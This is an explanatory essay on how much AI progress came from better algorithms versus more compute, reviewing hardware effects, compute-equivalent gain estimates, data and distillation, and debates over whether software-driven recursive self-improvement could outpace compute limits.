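Graphics chips affected the outcome of nearly all these contests, partly by accident. Hooker recounts that engineers built special chips for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but without a consumer market nobody could afford to keep improving them. Video games provided that market for graphics chips, which researchers began using for neural networks in the 2000s. In her terms, neural networks had been losing the hardware lottery until then.

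Hooker's main modern example is the capsule network, designed to handle rotated objects and the relations between parts better than convolution does. Paul Barham and Michael Isard reported in 2019 that its unusual operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics chips and Google's AI chips. This doesn't show that capsule networks would have been better on different hardware, and Hooker acknowledges how hard it is to know whether any idea would have succeeded that way.

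Strassen's method allows a rare comparison of the same algorithm on different chips. It beats conventional matrix multiplication on an H20 but loses to it on an H100. Pogue and Nicolici designed circuits for the method that do the additions at the same time as the multiplications. With two levels of recursion, their design needed 1.3 times fewer multipliers than a conventional one at the same speed, even for matrices as small as 24 × 24. Recurrent networks provide weaker evidence of the same kind. They returned to use after researchers rebuilt them out of dense multiplications, so the LSTM probably lost in part because it suited the chips badly. But the new models keep some layers of full attention, which suggests that a fixed-size memory was also a weakness.

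*Beyond Moore's Law* says current hardware may be holding back approaches such as text diffusion, which drafts many words at once and then refines them. This example is doubtful because refining many words together is highly parallel work, which current hardware does well. In 2025, Google demonstrated an experimental text diffusion model that wrote much faster than its ordinary models.

Specialised chips make it more expensive to try unusual ideas. Hooker wrote in 2020 that a new chip cost $30 million to $80 million, took two to three years to develop, and paid off only if it was used for more than three years. Chip makers therefore design for models that already sell. Saphra and colleagues reply that researchers can influence hardware too, by writing algorithms and software for new features before the chips are widely available. Chips have so far adapted to sparse weights only in part. Researchers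 had long known that they could delete many of a network's weights with little loss of accuracy, but the deleted weights were scattered irregularly, so graphics chips ran almost no faster. In 2020, Nvidia added circuits to the A100 that skip zeros and double its peak speed, but only if two of every four neighbouring weights are zero.

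## How much of language-model progress came from better algorithms

The transformer and FlashAttention were clear improvements, but measuring such changes one at a time doesn't show how much of the progress in language models came from better methods and how much from more compute. In roughly the decade to 2023, developers increased training compute about ten-million-fold while changing nearly every part of the design. Estimates of the yearly reduction in compute from better methods range from less than twofold to sixtyfold. They vary so widely partly because researchers have counted different things, and partly because the transformer's advantage grows with compute.

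### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers usually express an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same performance. If an old method reaches a given level of performance with 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP and a new one needs 2 × 10²⁰, the gain is 3.

Researchers often measure a language model's performance by its loss, which is how badly it predicts the next token. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because no one can always guess the next token. Researchers call this part irreducible and compare models by how far their loss is above it.

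A single number for the gain can be misleading, because a new method may reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3 at one level of performance and by a factor of 30 at a higher one.

### The first estimates

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI estimated the gain for image recognition. They re-implemented 15 popular networks and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 competition winner. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

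Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* objects that the answer depends on the chosen performance target. Algorithms look unimportant if the target is easy, because an early design can reach it with somewhat more compute, but they seem to explain almost everything if the target is so hard that an early design might need an enormous amount.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used statistics instead of retraining old models. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 that people had tested on the same few collections of text, and fitted a formula of this form:

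loss = A / (N × eᵖᵗ)^α + B / (D × e^(qt))^β

- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.
- t is the model's publication date in years, and p and q are the yearly rates of algorithmic progress.
- A, B, α and β are constants that the fit determines.

In this formula, a year of better algorithms has the same effect as making the model and its training text larger by fixed percentages. The researchers tried about 90 versions and chose one that predicted held-out models well. By that version's estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

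If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months, it falls by a factor of about 20,000 over ten years. The ends of the interval around that halving time give factors of about 340 and 100 million. Later researchers usually quote about 22,000 for the whole period. Growth in compute still contributed more, about seven orders of magnitude compared with about four from algorithms.

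Anson Ho and his co-authors had assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Ho later called this assumption "clearly false" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He cites Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times lower.

### Testing the changes one by one

If algorithms improved 22,000-fold, it should be possible to list the improvements and combine their effects. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They ran ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, undoing one change at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed.

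| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's main calculation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| A newer procedure for adjusting the weights (AdamW) | 1.67 |
| A newer way of marking word order (rotary encoding) | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function (SwiGLU) | 1.17 |
| A different schedule for the size of the adjustments | under 1.05 |

The changes also produced a smaller gain together than their separate results imply. Multiplying those results, including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but the researchers found only a 7.9-fold gain when they compared a modern transformer directly with an LSTM. They suggest that the parts of a design suit each other, so an older part may work worse in a modern model than in the model it was built for. Undoing one change in a modern model would then overstate how much that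 change had helped.

The size of this shortfall is uncertain. For four changes made since 2017, the separate results multiply to 3.55. The researchers measured a combined result of 1.33 when they compared curves fitted to many training runs, and 2.7 when they compared individual runs.

They then included estimates from other papers. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, might save a factor of 2, better data a factor of 3 and better ways of splitting text into tokens a factor of 1.6. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives about 76, roughly 1/290 of 22,000.

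### Two changes that matter more at larger scale

To look for the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and found that the transformers' advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to get within 3.4 of the irreducible loss, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. But a modern transformer and one without the later design changes improved with scale at almost the same rate, so those changes helped about equally at every size tested.

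Another change with a growing effect was in how developers divided compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of training text should grow about equally, a rule named after their model Chinchilla.

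At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the level Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023, Kaplan's rule gives a model with about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla rule gives one with about 6 billion parameters trained on 370 billion tokens. By their formulas, a model that follows the Chinchilla rule needs 3.7 times less compute to match one that follows Kaplan's. Counting this saving as progress assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022, which is unclear for many models.

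Extending both results to the budgets of 2023 gives the following reconstruction:

| Source | Gain in 2023 | Share in logarithmic terms |
|---|---|---|
| Switching from LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Switching from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. If two changes each save a factor of 10, for a total of 100, each gets half the credit. By this measure, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. The full reconstructed gain is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. The researchers suggest that better data, smaller inventions and errors in their extrapolation could explain the difference.

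### Why one invention can look like steady progress

The growing gain follows from the way loss falls with compute. Suppose the reducible loss falls as C⁻ᵃ for the old method and C⁻ᵇ for the new one, where C is compute and b is greater than a. Choose the units so that the two methods are equally good at C = 1. To match the old method running on C, the new one needs an amount C′ for which

(C′)⁻ᵇ = C⁻ᵃ, so C′ = C^(a/b)

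The compute-equivalent gain is C divided by C′:

gain = C^(1 − a/b)

If a and b are equal, the exponent is zero and the gain stays constant. If b is greater than a, the gain grows as long as both trends hold.

Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, so the gain is the square root of C. The new method then needs 10 units of compute to match the old one running on 100, a gain of 10, and 100 units to match the old one running on 10,000, a gain of 100.

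Suppose a developer adopts the new method and multiplies its budget by ten every year without changing anything else. Its algorithms will appear to improve tenfold every year when compared with the old method, even though they are the same ones it used the year before.

Gundlach and colleagues measured exponents that are much closer together, 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer. The transformer's gain over the LSTM therefore grows as C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute, or about 1.9-fold for each tenfold increase in C. Developers were increasing the transformer's compute, however, and the gain grows as that compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39.

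Training compute for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so the gain over an LSTM would grow by 73% a year, or 59% with the older transformer's exponent. Gundlach and colleagues give 63%. The same series of models has a constant twofold gain over an ordinary transformer, which comes from mixture of experts.

Ho and colleagues tested formulas in which the exponents changed over time. These predicted the performance of held-out models about as well as the simpler formula did, so the researchers could not tell from their data whether developers kept finding new methods or kept getting more out of an old one.

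### How reliable the reconstruction is

The largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and most of the 3,360-fold gain comes from extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the LSTM's trend by about five orders of magnitude. Over that range, a small error in an exponent produces a large error in the estimate. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the estimated gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

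The total has also changed between versions of the paper. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites 6,930 for the same years, and Epoch AI quotes more than 20,000 from an earlier version, for a somewhat larger budget. The main conclusion has changed less, since the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every sensitivity test.

The LSTM baseline is another weakness. The researchers used a single-layer LSTM because a two-layer version did worse at the sizes they could test, but this may not hold for much larger networks. Few people have studied how best to scale up an LSTM, while transformers have had years of tuning. A better-tuned LSTM might have a steeper curve, which would shrink the transformer's apparent advantage.

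The estimates agree better at the scale of 2017, which requires less extrapolation. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer's gain at that scale was about 60-fold, and Gundlach and colleagues later estimated about 77-fold. A team at the University of Chicago estimated a 20- to 50-fold gain at around 10¹⁹ FLOP.

That team also ran its own small experiments, which Josephson (2025) described in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, an article in Epoch AI's newsletter. They combined a normalisation method, rotary encoding and FlashAttention in a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters, and found a gain of about 3.5. This isn't directly comparable with Gundlach's figures, because FlashAttention saves time rather than arithmetic. Multi-query attention, which saves memory in large models, gave no gain in training at this size. Like Gundlach and colleagues, Josephson concludes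 that the changes that help at every scale together give a much smaller gain than the transformer alone.

Mixture of experts may also be one of the scale-dependent changes. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both studies, the gain grew with compute. Gundlach and colleagues had assumed a constant twofold gain.

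The size of the compute budget therefore affects how software gains compare with hardware gains. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that someone training with 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained only about 20-fold from better algorithms, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law gives over ten years. Using the paper's earlier figures, Forethought calculates that algorithmic efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months if budgets had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, compared with every 7 months as budgets grew. Most of the slower gain still came from the switch to transformers.

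### Faster estimates from benchmarks

More recent studies measure scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) instead of loss. Each benchmark is useful for only a few years, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly all of them correctly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) links 38 benchmarks using models tested on several of them. It uses 1,324 scores from 179 models to place each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on one scale. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

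The researchers used this scale to estimate how much less compute newer models needed to reach the same capability. Their main estimate was a factor of 6 a year, with a range of 2 to 50 across model families. Two other analyses of the data gave 10 and 20.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives even higher figures. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies risks from advanced AI. For each level of capability, its analyst took the models from 2023 to 2025 that each reached that level with less compute than any before, and fitted a line to estimate how fast the compute needed was falling. The median rate was a 16-fold fall per year, and an average that gave more weight to the levels the analyst trusted most was about 60-fold. The analyst forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

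These figures describe catch-up progress, meaning how much less compute it takes to match what somebody else's model can already do. Improving the best model with the same compute is harder, because there is no stronger model to copy.

Trend lines like these also rest on few models, and outsiders often have to guess how much compute a company used. Epoch AI gives the extreme example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that pace continued for a year, compute efficiency would improve 244-million-fold. Developers may also have tuned newer models to do well on benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is in ordinary use.

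Ho's own best guess, counting all kinds of training, is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He finds this puzzling because that rate would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which appeared almost six years earlier, although the two designs are not very different.

### How much was better data

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most of the progress compute doesn't explain came from better training data, so calling it all "algorithmic progress" is misleading. He sees more real changes in methods recently, including new forms of attention and reinforcement learning that works, though he thinks the success of reinforcement learning also depended on data.

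Patel and Han (2026) tested this directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one public model design and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained the possible combinations of design and text with budgets of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The earliest collection came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the latest from pages that a trained program had picked as likely to improve a model. They scored the trained models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

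At the largest budget, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. If these savings multiplied, making both changes would cut compute by a factor of 44, but it did so by only about 15 (1.57-fold a year for six years). Gundlach's ablations showed a similar shortfall.

Better data selection may have helped the largest models less. A small network has little capacity, so it benefits from carefully chosen text. A large one can learn from a wider mixture, and may run short of good text if developers filter too strictly. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at small compute budgets but hurt at large ones. That would be the opposite of the transformer's advantage, which grows with scale. Patel and Han add that many improvements in model design don't show up as compute savings, because their main purpose was to keep very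 large training runs from breaking down.

The share of progress credited to better data also depends on the test. Training on educational text helps a model answer exam questions, but it may do less to help it predict ordinary prose. Better data can therefore explain more of the fast progress estimated from benchmarks than of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated from loss.

### Distillation and training after pretraining

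Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, also inflates the estimates. It takes far less compute than training the small model from scratch to the same standard. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3% of BERT's training compute. The apparent 33-fold gain leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Distillation therefore speeds up catch-up progress without reducing the compute needed to train the first model at a new level.

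Most of these estimates also count little of the progress in post-training, the further training that teaches a text-predicting model to follow instructions or work through problems. Ho and a colleague estimated in 2025 that early reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times as much pretraining compute, though each answer takes more computation. Companies publish too little about their post-training for outsiders to measure a yearly trend.

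### What each rate measures

Converting the main results to yearly rates makes the differences easier to see:

| Estimate | What the researchers measured | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Compute to reach a test score with a small budget, 2019–2025 | 1.6 |
| Hernandez and Brown | Compute to match AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Compute saved relative to an LSTM as budgets grew, 2012–2023 | 2.1 |
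| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Compute to reach a given loss, 2012–2023 | about 3 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Compute to reach a given capability across many benchmarks | 6 |
| MIRI | Least compute of any model to reach a known capability, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 |

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that agreement between rates can also be misleading. He thinks it is a coincidence that three claims all put progress at roughly three- to fourfold a year: Ho's 2024 estimate, a guess by Anthropic head Dario Amodei, and a study of the cost of running a model of a given quality. In his view, Ho's figure mostly reflects the growing advantage of transformers over LSTMs, and running costs fell mainly because developers distilled better large models into small ones.

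He suspects that Amodei's figure includes double-counting. Suppose a company's chips do useful work 60% of the time. It buys more chips, coordination problems lower that share to 40%, and engineers bring it back to 60%. If the company counts this as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and also counts all the new chips as extra compute, it has counted the same improvement twice. This engineering takes great skill, but the gains from it are limited because chips can't do useful work more than 100% of the time.

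Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core learning method since 2018 have produced a gain of less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. He checks this against nanochat, a small program that matches GPT-2's test scores. Training nanochat costs about $73, while training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, a nearly 600-fold drop in seven years. He suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning methods for 5, tuning for the particular machines for 2.5 and better data for 8.

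Byrnes guessed these four numbers to fit the total, and he stresses that he has no experience training language models. Still, they illustrate how a 600-fold saving could include only a fivefold improvement in the learning method itself.

### The best models and the cheapest ones

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) separated methods shared across the field from those particular to one company. They analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Thompson also worked on the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues and on Gundlach's paper, so the three studies are not fully independent.

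Shared algorithmic progress cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.5 between the first part of this period and the last. In the researchers' data, the compute used to train the top-scoring models grew by a factor of nearly 5,000. The researchers attribute 80 to 90% of the best models' performance to compute, and find that growth in compute alone could explain the whole improvement at the top. The last of these top models, GPT-4.5, was not a reasoning model, so the result is weak evidence about the gains from post-training since then. Epoch AI also points out that the best models kept improving in the following year without much growth in training compute. It thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

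Methods mattered much more below the frontier. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score on the same test fell 50-fold, with shared and company-specific improvements contributing about equally. Within a single company, even after adjusting for release date, a model near the top of the efficiency range made about 41 times better use of its compute than one near the bottom.

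## Whether new algorithms can drive AI progress without more compute

These estimates all come from years when developers were buying far more compute, so they don't show how fast AI would have improved on a fixed supply of chips. People who argue about that case often mean different things, because compute could limit progress in three ways. A good algorithm may need a lot of compute to run. Researchers may need a lot to find it, because they have to test many ideas that fail. Or the algorithm may need little compute to run or find, but save little except at a very large scale.

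### The argument from video games

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about AI and neuroscience, argued in 2023 that insight alone can drive only limited progress. His example was video games, where hardware and software evolved together. Every few years, a new generation of hardware offered several times the speed, bandwidth and memory of the last. Developers could run their old algorithms faster on it, but they often did better with new ones. Each generation partly reset the limit of what software could do, and programmers did not need decades to explore what the new machines made possible. In Cannell's view, they exhausted the potential of the old Atari consoles long ago. Even a very clever engineer is unlikely to get the modern Unreal Engine 5 running on a GeForce 2, a graphics card from 2000, let alone on an Atari 2600 from 1977.

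Cannell argued against the idea that an AI could improve itself by many orders of magnitude within days or hours. He thought that evolution and AI researchers had both searched widely through possible designs and kept arriving at neural networks, so a drastically better design was unlikely. He thought large gains were possible in some areas, perhaps a few orders of magnitude, but expected developers to need much of that just to reach powerful AI.

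The example is good evidence that algorithms need compute to run. Kajiya published path tracing in 1986, but it did not help film studios until their computers were fast enough. The example is weaker evidence that programmers soon reach the limit of a machine. By Hippke's estimate, a chess program from 2016 would have matched Kasparov on a 1994 PC, so programmers in 1994 were far from the limit of their own computers. SAT solvers from the late 2010s also did far better on a 1999 computer than solvers from around 1999.

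Games may be a field where the lag is short. Many studios compete on the same console for years, and they can see immediately whether a trick works. They also stop improving a game when it sells, so a finished game doesn't prove that the machine could do no more. Still, chess programs and solvers improved gradually over decades, not in the sudden jump that Cannell was arguing against.

### Whether a far cheaper kind of AI exists

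Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, is the best-known defender of the sudden jump. In the scenario he made popular, a small team builds a system that repeatedly improves itself, going from unimpressive to far beyond human ability in days, weeks or perhaps months, on very little compute. Steven Byrnes summarises the reasoning in a 2025 post, *Foom & Doom 1*. Yudkowsky thinks human brains are extremely inefficient and human institutions even more so. He therefore expects an AI to be much better than people at AI research and to find improvements they had missed.

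Byrnes also expects a sudden jump, but he doesn't think it requires an AI that improves itself. He thinks language models are the wrong kind of algorithm and that somebody will eventually find a much better one, which he calls brain-like AGI. His evidence is the human cortex. It has roughly the same structure throughout, its design has to fit in a fairly small genome, and that one design enabled humans to invent farming, science and computers. Nobody knows how it works, so at least one very powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

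His numbers are extreme. He guesses that an AI as capable and as fast as a person would need about one gaming graphics card, both to train and to run. He also guesses that going from the new approach's first impressive results to superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research, and at most about two years of calendar time.

Cannell also started from the brain, but his estimate of the compute is much higher than Byrnes's. He estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second. Because most of the brain's connections are idle at any moment and graphics chips handle such irregular work badly, he counted this as up to 10¹⁶ ordinary operations a second. Over 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, that comes to 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations. Allowing for slow memory, he estimated that training a human-level AI would take 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP. Byrnes expects the new approach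 to take a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. The largest of those took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so his figure is around 2.5 × 10²¹, about 1/400 of the low end of Cannell's range.

The brain is proof that an algorithm of this kind exists, but not that it would fit on a graphics card. That depends on how much of the brain's activity a program would have to copy, which nobody knows. The brain also gives no indication of when people will find the algorithm. Byrnes answers the objection that somebody would have found such a valuable algorithm already by pointing to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. It has gone unsolved for years despite a million-dollar prize, yet its proof might turn out to be short. That is a fair answer, but it is equally consistent with nobody finding the algorithm for another century. Byrnes says it will probably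 take 5 to 25 years, and adds "but who knows really".

Byrnes and Cannell draw different conclusions from similar views of how algorithms improve. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes contrasts two schools of thought. One holds that people who try to do something in machine learning soon get close to the best that their data and hardware allow. The other holds that getting from the first version to the best one takes thousands of person-years of small discoveries. He favours the first, and thinks the history of language models mildly supports it, because he counts only small improvements to the core learning method since the transformer. Cannell says much the same about games. Cannell takes the short time between a first version and a near-best one to mean that little is left to find, while Byrnes takes it to mean that a new approach would improve very fast once it worked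 at all. They disagree about whether such an approach exists, and the history of older algorithms can't settle that.

Byrnes's forecast that language models will never carry out large projects without help looks less likely to hold than it did in 2025. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days, up from a few seconds in 2023. Even if language models get much further than Byrnes expected, he could still be right that an algorithm that needs less compute is possible.

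### Sutton on language models

Sutton also expects something else to overtake language models, and his reason comes from the bitter lesson. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, Patel asked him about people who cite his essay to justify building ever larger language models. Sutton called it "an interesting question" whether these models are a case of the lesson. They use massive computation and improve with more of it until the internet text runs out. But they also build in a great deal of human knowledge, because people wrote the text.

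Sutton expects systems that learn from experience, by trying things and seeing what happens, to outperform language models and scale further. If he is right, language models would be another method that relied on human knowledge and was surpassed. Patel objected that developers could start with a language model and then let it learn from experience, as they already do when they train models on mathematics problems. Sutton answered that starting from human knowledge need not be bad, but that in practice "it has always turned out to be bad", and guessed that people get attached to the approach they know.

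Building in human knowledge sometimes limits a system, but not always. AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had learned from human games. But Go-specific inputs and predictions let KataGo train with less compute without holding it back, and Stockfish has remained the top chess engine with a network whose design depends on how chess pieces move. Language models may resemble the earlier AlphaGo if what they learn from people limits what they can learn later, or KataGo if it doesn't.

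Patel also asked whether the lesson would still hold once AI systems could do research themselves. Hand-built solutions lose because human researchers are scarce while computation grows. If the same chips could run millions of AI researchers, research labour would grow as fast as computation, and hand-built solutions might make sense again. Sutton replied that the lesson was an empirical observation about a particular 70 years and "doesn't necessarily have to apply to the next 70 years."

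### Did cheap compute cause the discoveries?

*Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, a 2023 post, used estimates like those in the previous section to argue that better algorithms had overtaken extra compute as the main source of progress. In the comments, the writer Gwern Branwen objected that people misread such estimates. Running a new program on an old computer shows how well it performs there, but not whether anyone would have written it if computers had stayed slow.

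He gave several reasons to think they would not. When compute is scarce, researchers spend their time on small hand-made adjustments that have no lasting value. They lack the compute for the trial and error behind most discoveries, even if the published paper describes a neater process. They can test a good idea only on a small scale, so the results convince nobody and the paper goes unread. Branwen asked his readers to imagine that graphics cards had stopped improving in 2011, at 3 gigabytes of memory. He found it absurd to think that researchers would still have produced AlphaGo and GPT-4, only at half the speed. If hardware accounts for half of progress in the tests, he concluded, its true share must be higher.

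The reply in the same discussion was that software research needs many fairly small training runs rather than one enormous run, so limits on the largest runs would do little to stop it. Branwen had already argued that if small experiments were enough, the deep learning revolution would have started much earlier, instead of waiting until a graduate student could afford a powerful graphics card. The two positions are compatible up to a point, since a run that counts as small today would have been enormous in 2011. Another commenter pointed out that a tax on all AI chips would make small runs more expensive too, whereas a limit on the size of a single run would not.

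Of the two improvements that mattered most in language models, the transformer was detectably better at small scale, while the Chinchilla rule helped only at large scale. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, Forethought estimates that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28-fold at 10¹⁷. An H100 chip can do 10¹⁵ operations in about a second at peak speed, so a very small experiment would have been enough to notice the difference, provided that somebody had thought of the transformer and tuned it well. The Chinchilla rule was no better than Kaplan's even at 10²⁰ FLOP, a hundred thousand times as much compute, so researchers with small compute budgets could not have noticed its advantage. Byrnes adds that finding the error in Kaplan's rule required a series of very large training runs.

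Companies' use of compute suggests that experiments take a lot of it in total, whatever the size of each one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research compute in 2024 for the final training runs of its products. The other 90% went to experiments and other training that did not end up in a public model. The estimate doesn't show how many of those experiments were necessary, but a company short of chips had good reason to cut unnecessary ones.

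### A formula for research output

Economists have a standard formula for cases like this, where two inputs are both useful but can only partly replace each other:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

- Y is the research output, in this case the speed at which AI software improves.
- K is the compute available for research.
- L is the research labour, whether people or AI systems do it.
- ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is 1, they replace each other perfectly. The further ρ falls below zero, the more each depends on the other.

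Choose the units so that K, L and Y are all 1 today. If compute stays fixed, K^ρ remains 1. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, because a large number raised to a negative power is small. With unlimited labour, only the first term is left:

Y = (½)^(1/ρ) = 2^(−1/ρ)

For ρ = −0.2, the result is 2⁵, or 32. Even an unlimited number of perfect researchers could then make progress no more than 32 times as fast as it is today. For ρ = −0.4 it is 2^2.5, or about 5.7. Smaller increases in labour give the following speeds:

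| Research labour multiplied by | ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| No limit | 2 | 5.7 | 32 | No limit |

At ρ = 0 the formula becomes the square root of K × L, which has no ceiling.

The row for 1,000 is the most relevant, because Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI systems can do expert-level research at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people it employs. With a thousandfold increase, progress would be about 5 times as fast for ρ = −0.4 and 10 times as fast for ρ = −0.2. These figures are somewhat high, because a chip running an AI researcher can't run an experiment at the same time.

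### What value ρ has

Epoch AI argued for a low ceiling, citing a 2014 study of American manufacturing by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval that found an elasticity of substitution of 0.7. This elasticity, σ, measures how readily firms switch from one input to the other when relative prices change. Since ρ = 1 − 1/σ, an elasticity of 0.7 gives ρ = −0.43, usually rounded to −0.4. Epoch AI concluded that with a value like this, an acceleration driven by software alone would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

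Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives economists' estimates as −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100. None of these estimates is about AI research.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ for AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their main model, compute and labour were strong substitutes, so compute would not hold back an acceleration. That model assumes researchers can learn what they need from experiments of any size. When Whitfill and Wu assumed instead that useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, the estimate of σ fell to about zero. If σ is zero, output depends entirely on the scarcer input, so when compute is scarcer, extra researchers add nothing without extra compute.

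The data were poor, particularly on wages and on how much compute companies use for research, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They do explain that the answer depends on whether small experiments reliably predict what will happen in large models. If they do, researchers' labour can produce most of the progress. Jones predicted results on large Hex boards from results on small ones, but MiniMax found that the weaknesses of its linear attention appeared only at larger scale.

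### Forethought's doubts about the ceiling

Forethought calls its analysis a rough research note, and thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0 for AI research, partly because economists' estimates of ρ may not apply there. Economists usually measure what happens within a year or so, before firms can reorganise, and studies over longer periods find values closer to zero. A company with millions of fast AI workers might reorganise its research in days or weeks. The estimates also come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, but here people apply them to changes of a thousandfold or more. And they measure the effect of more workers, whereas AI researchers might also become smarter and faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Forethought cites, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best one.

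These are good reasons to distrust −0.4, but they don't show that the right number is higher, because an estimate applied outside its range can be too high or too low.

Forethought's other reasons are about AI research itself. Researchers need experiments, and each improvement in efficiency lets them run more on the same chips. In the formula, K then grows even though nobody buys hardware, and doubling K doubles the ceiling. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count, and that efficiency gains don't allow more of those, because the largest models keep growing. Forethought replies that over the past ten years the world's chips could run fewer and fewer such experiments, since the largest training runs grew much faster than the total supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down.

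If Gundlach and colleagues are right, that reply is weaker than it looks, because the transformer's growing advantage could have hidden a slowdown in new discoveries.

Forethought also finds the ceilings implausible. A ceiling below 10 would mean that trillions of superintelligent researchers could not make progress ten times as fast, although they could design better experiments, stop the hopeless ones early and optimise every part of the system. This is an intuition informed by conversations with AI researchers, and Forethought says that a sceptic could accept the low ceiling. Finally, Forethought argues that AI can improve by several routes, and only one of them has to work without more compute.

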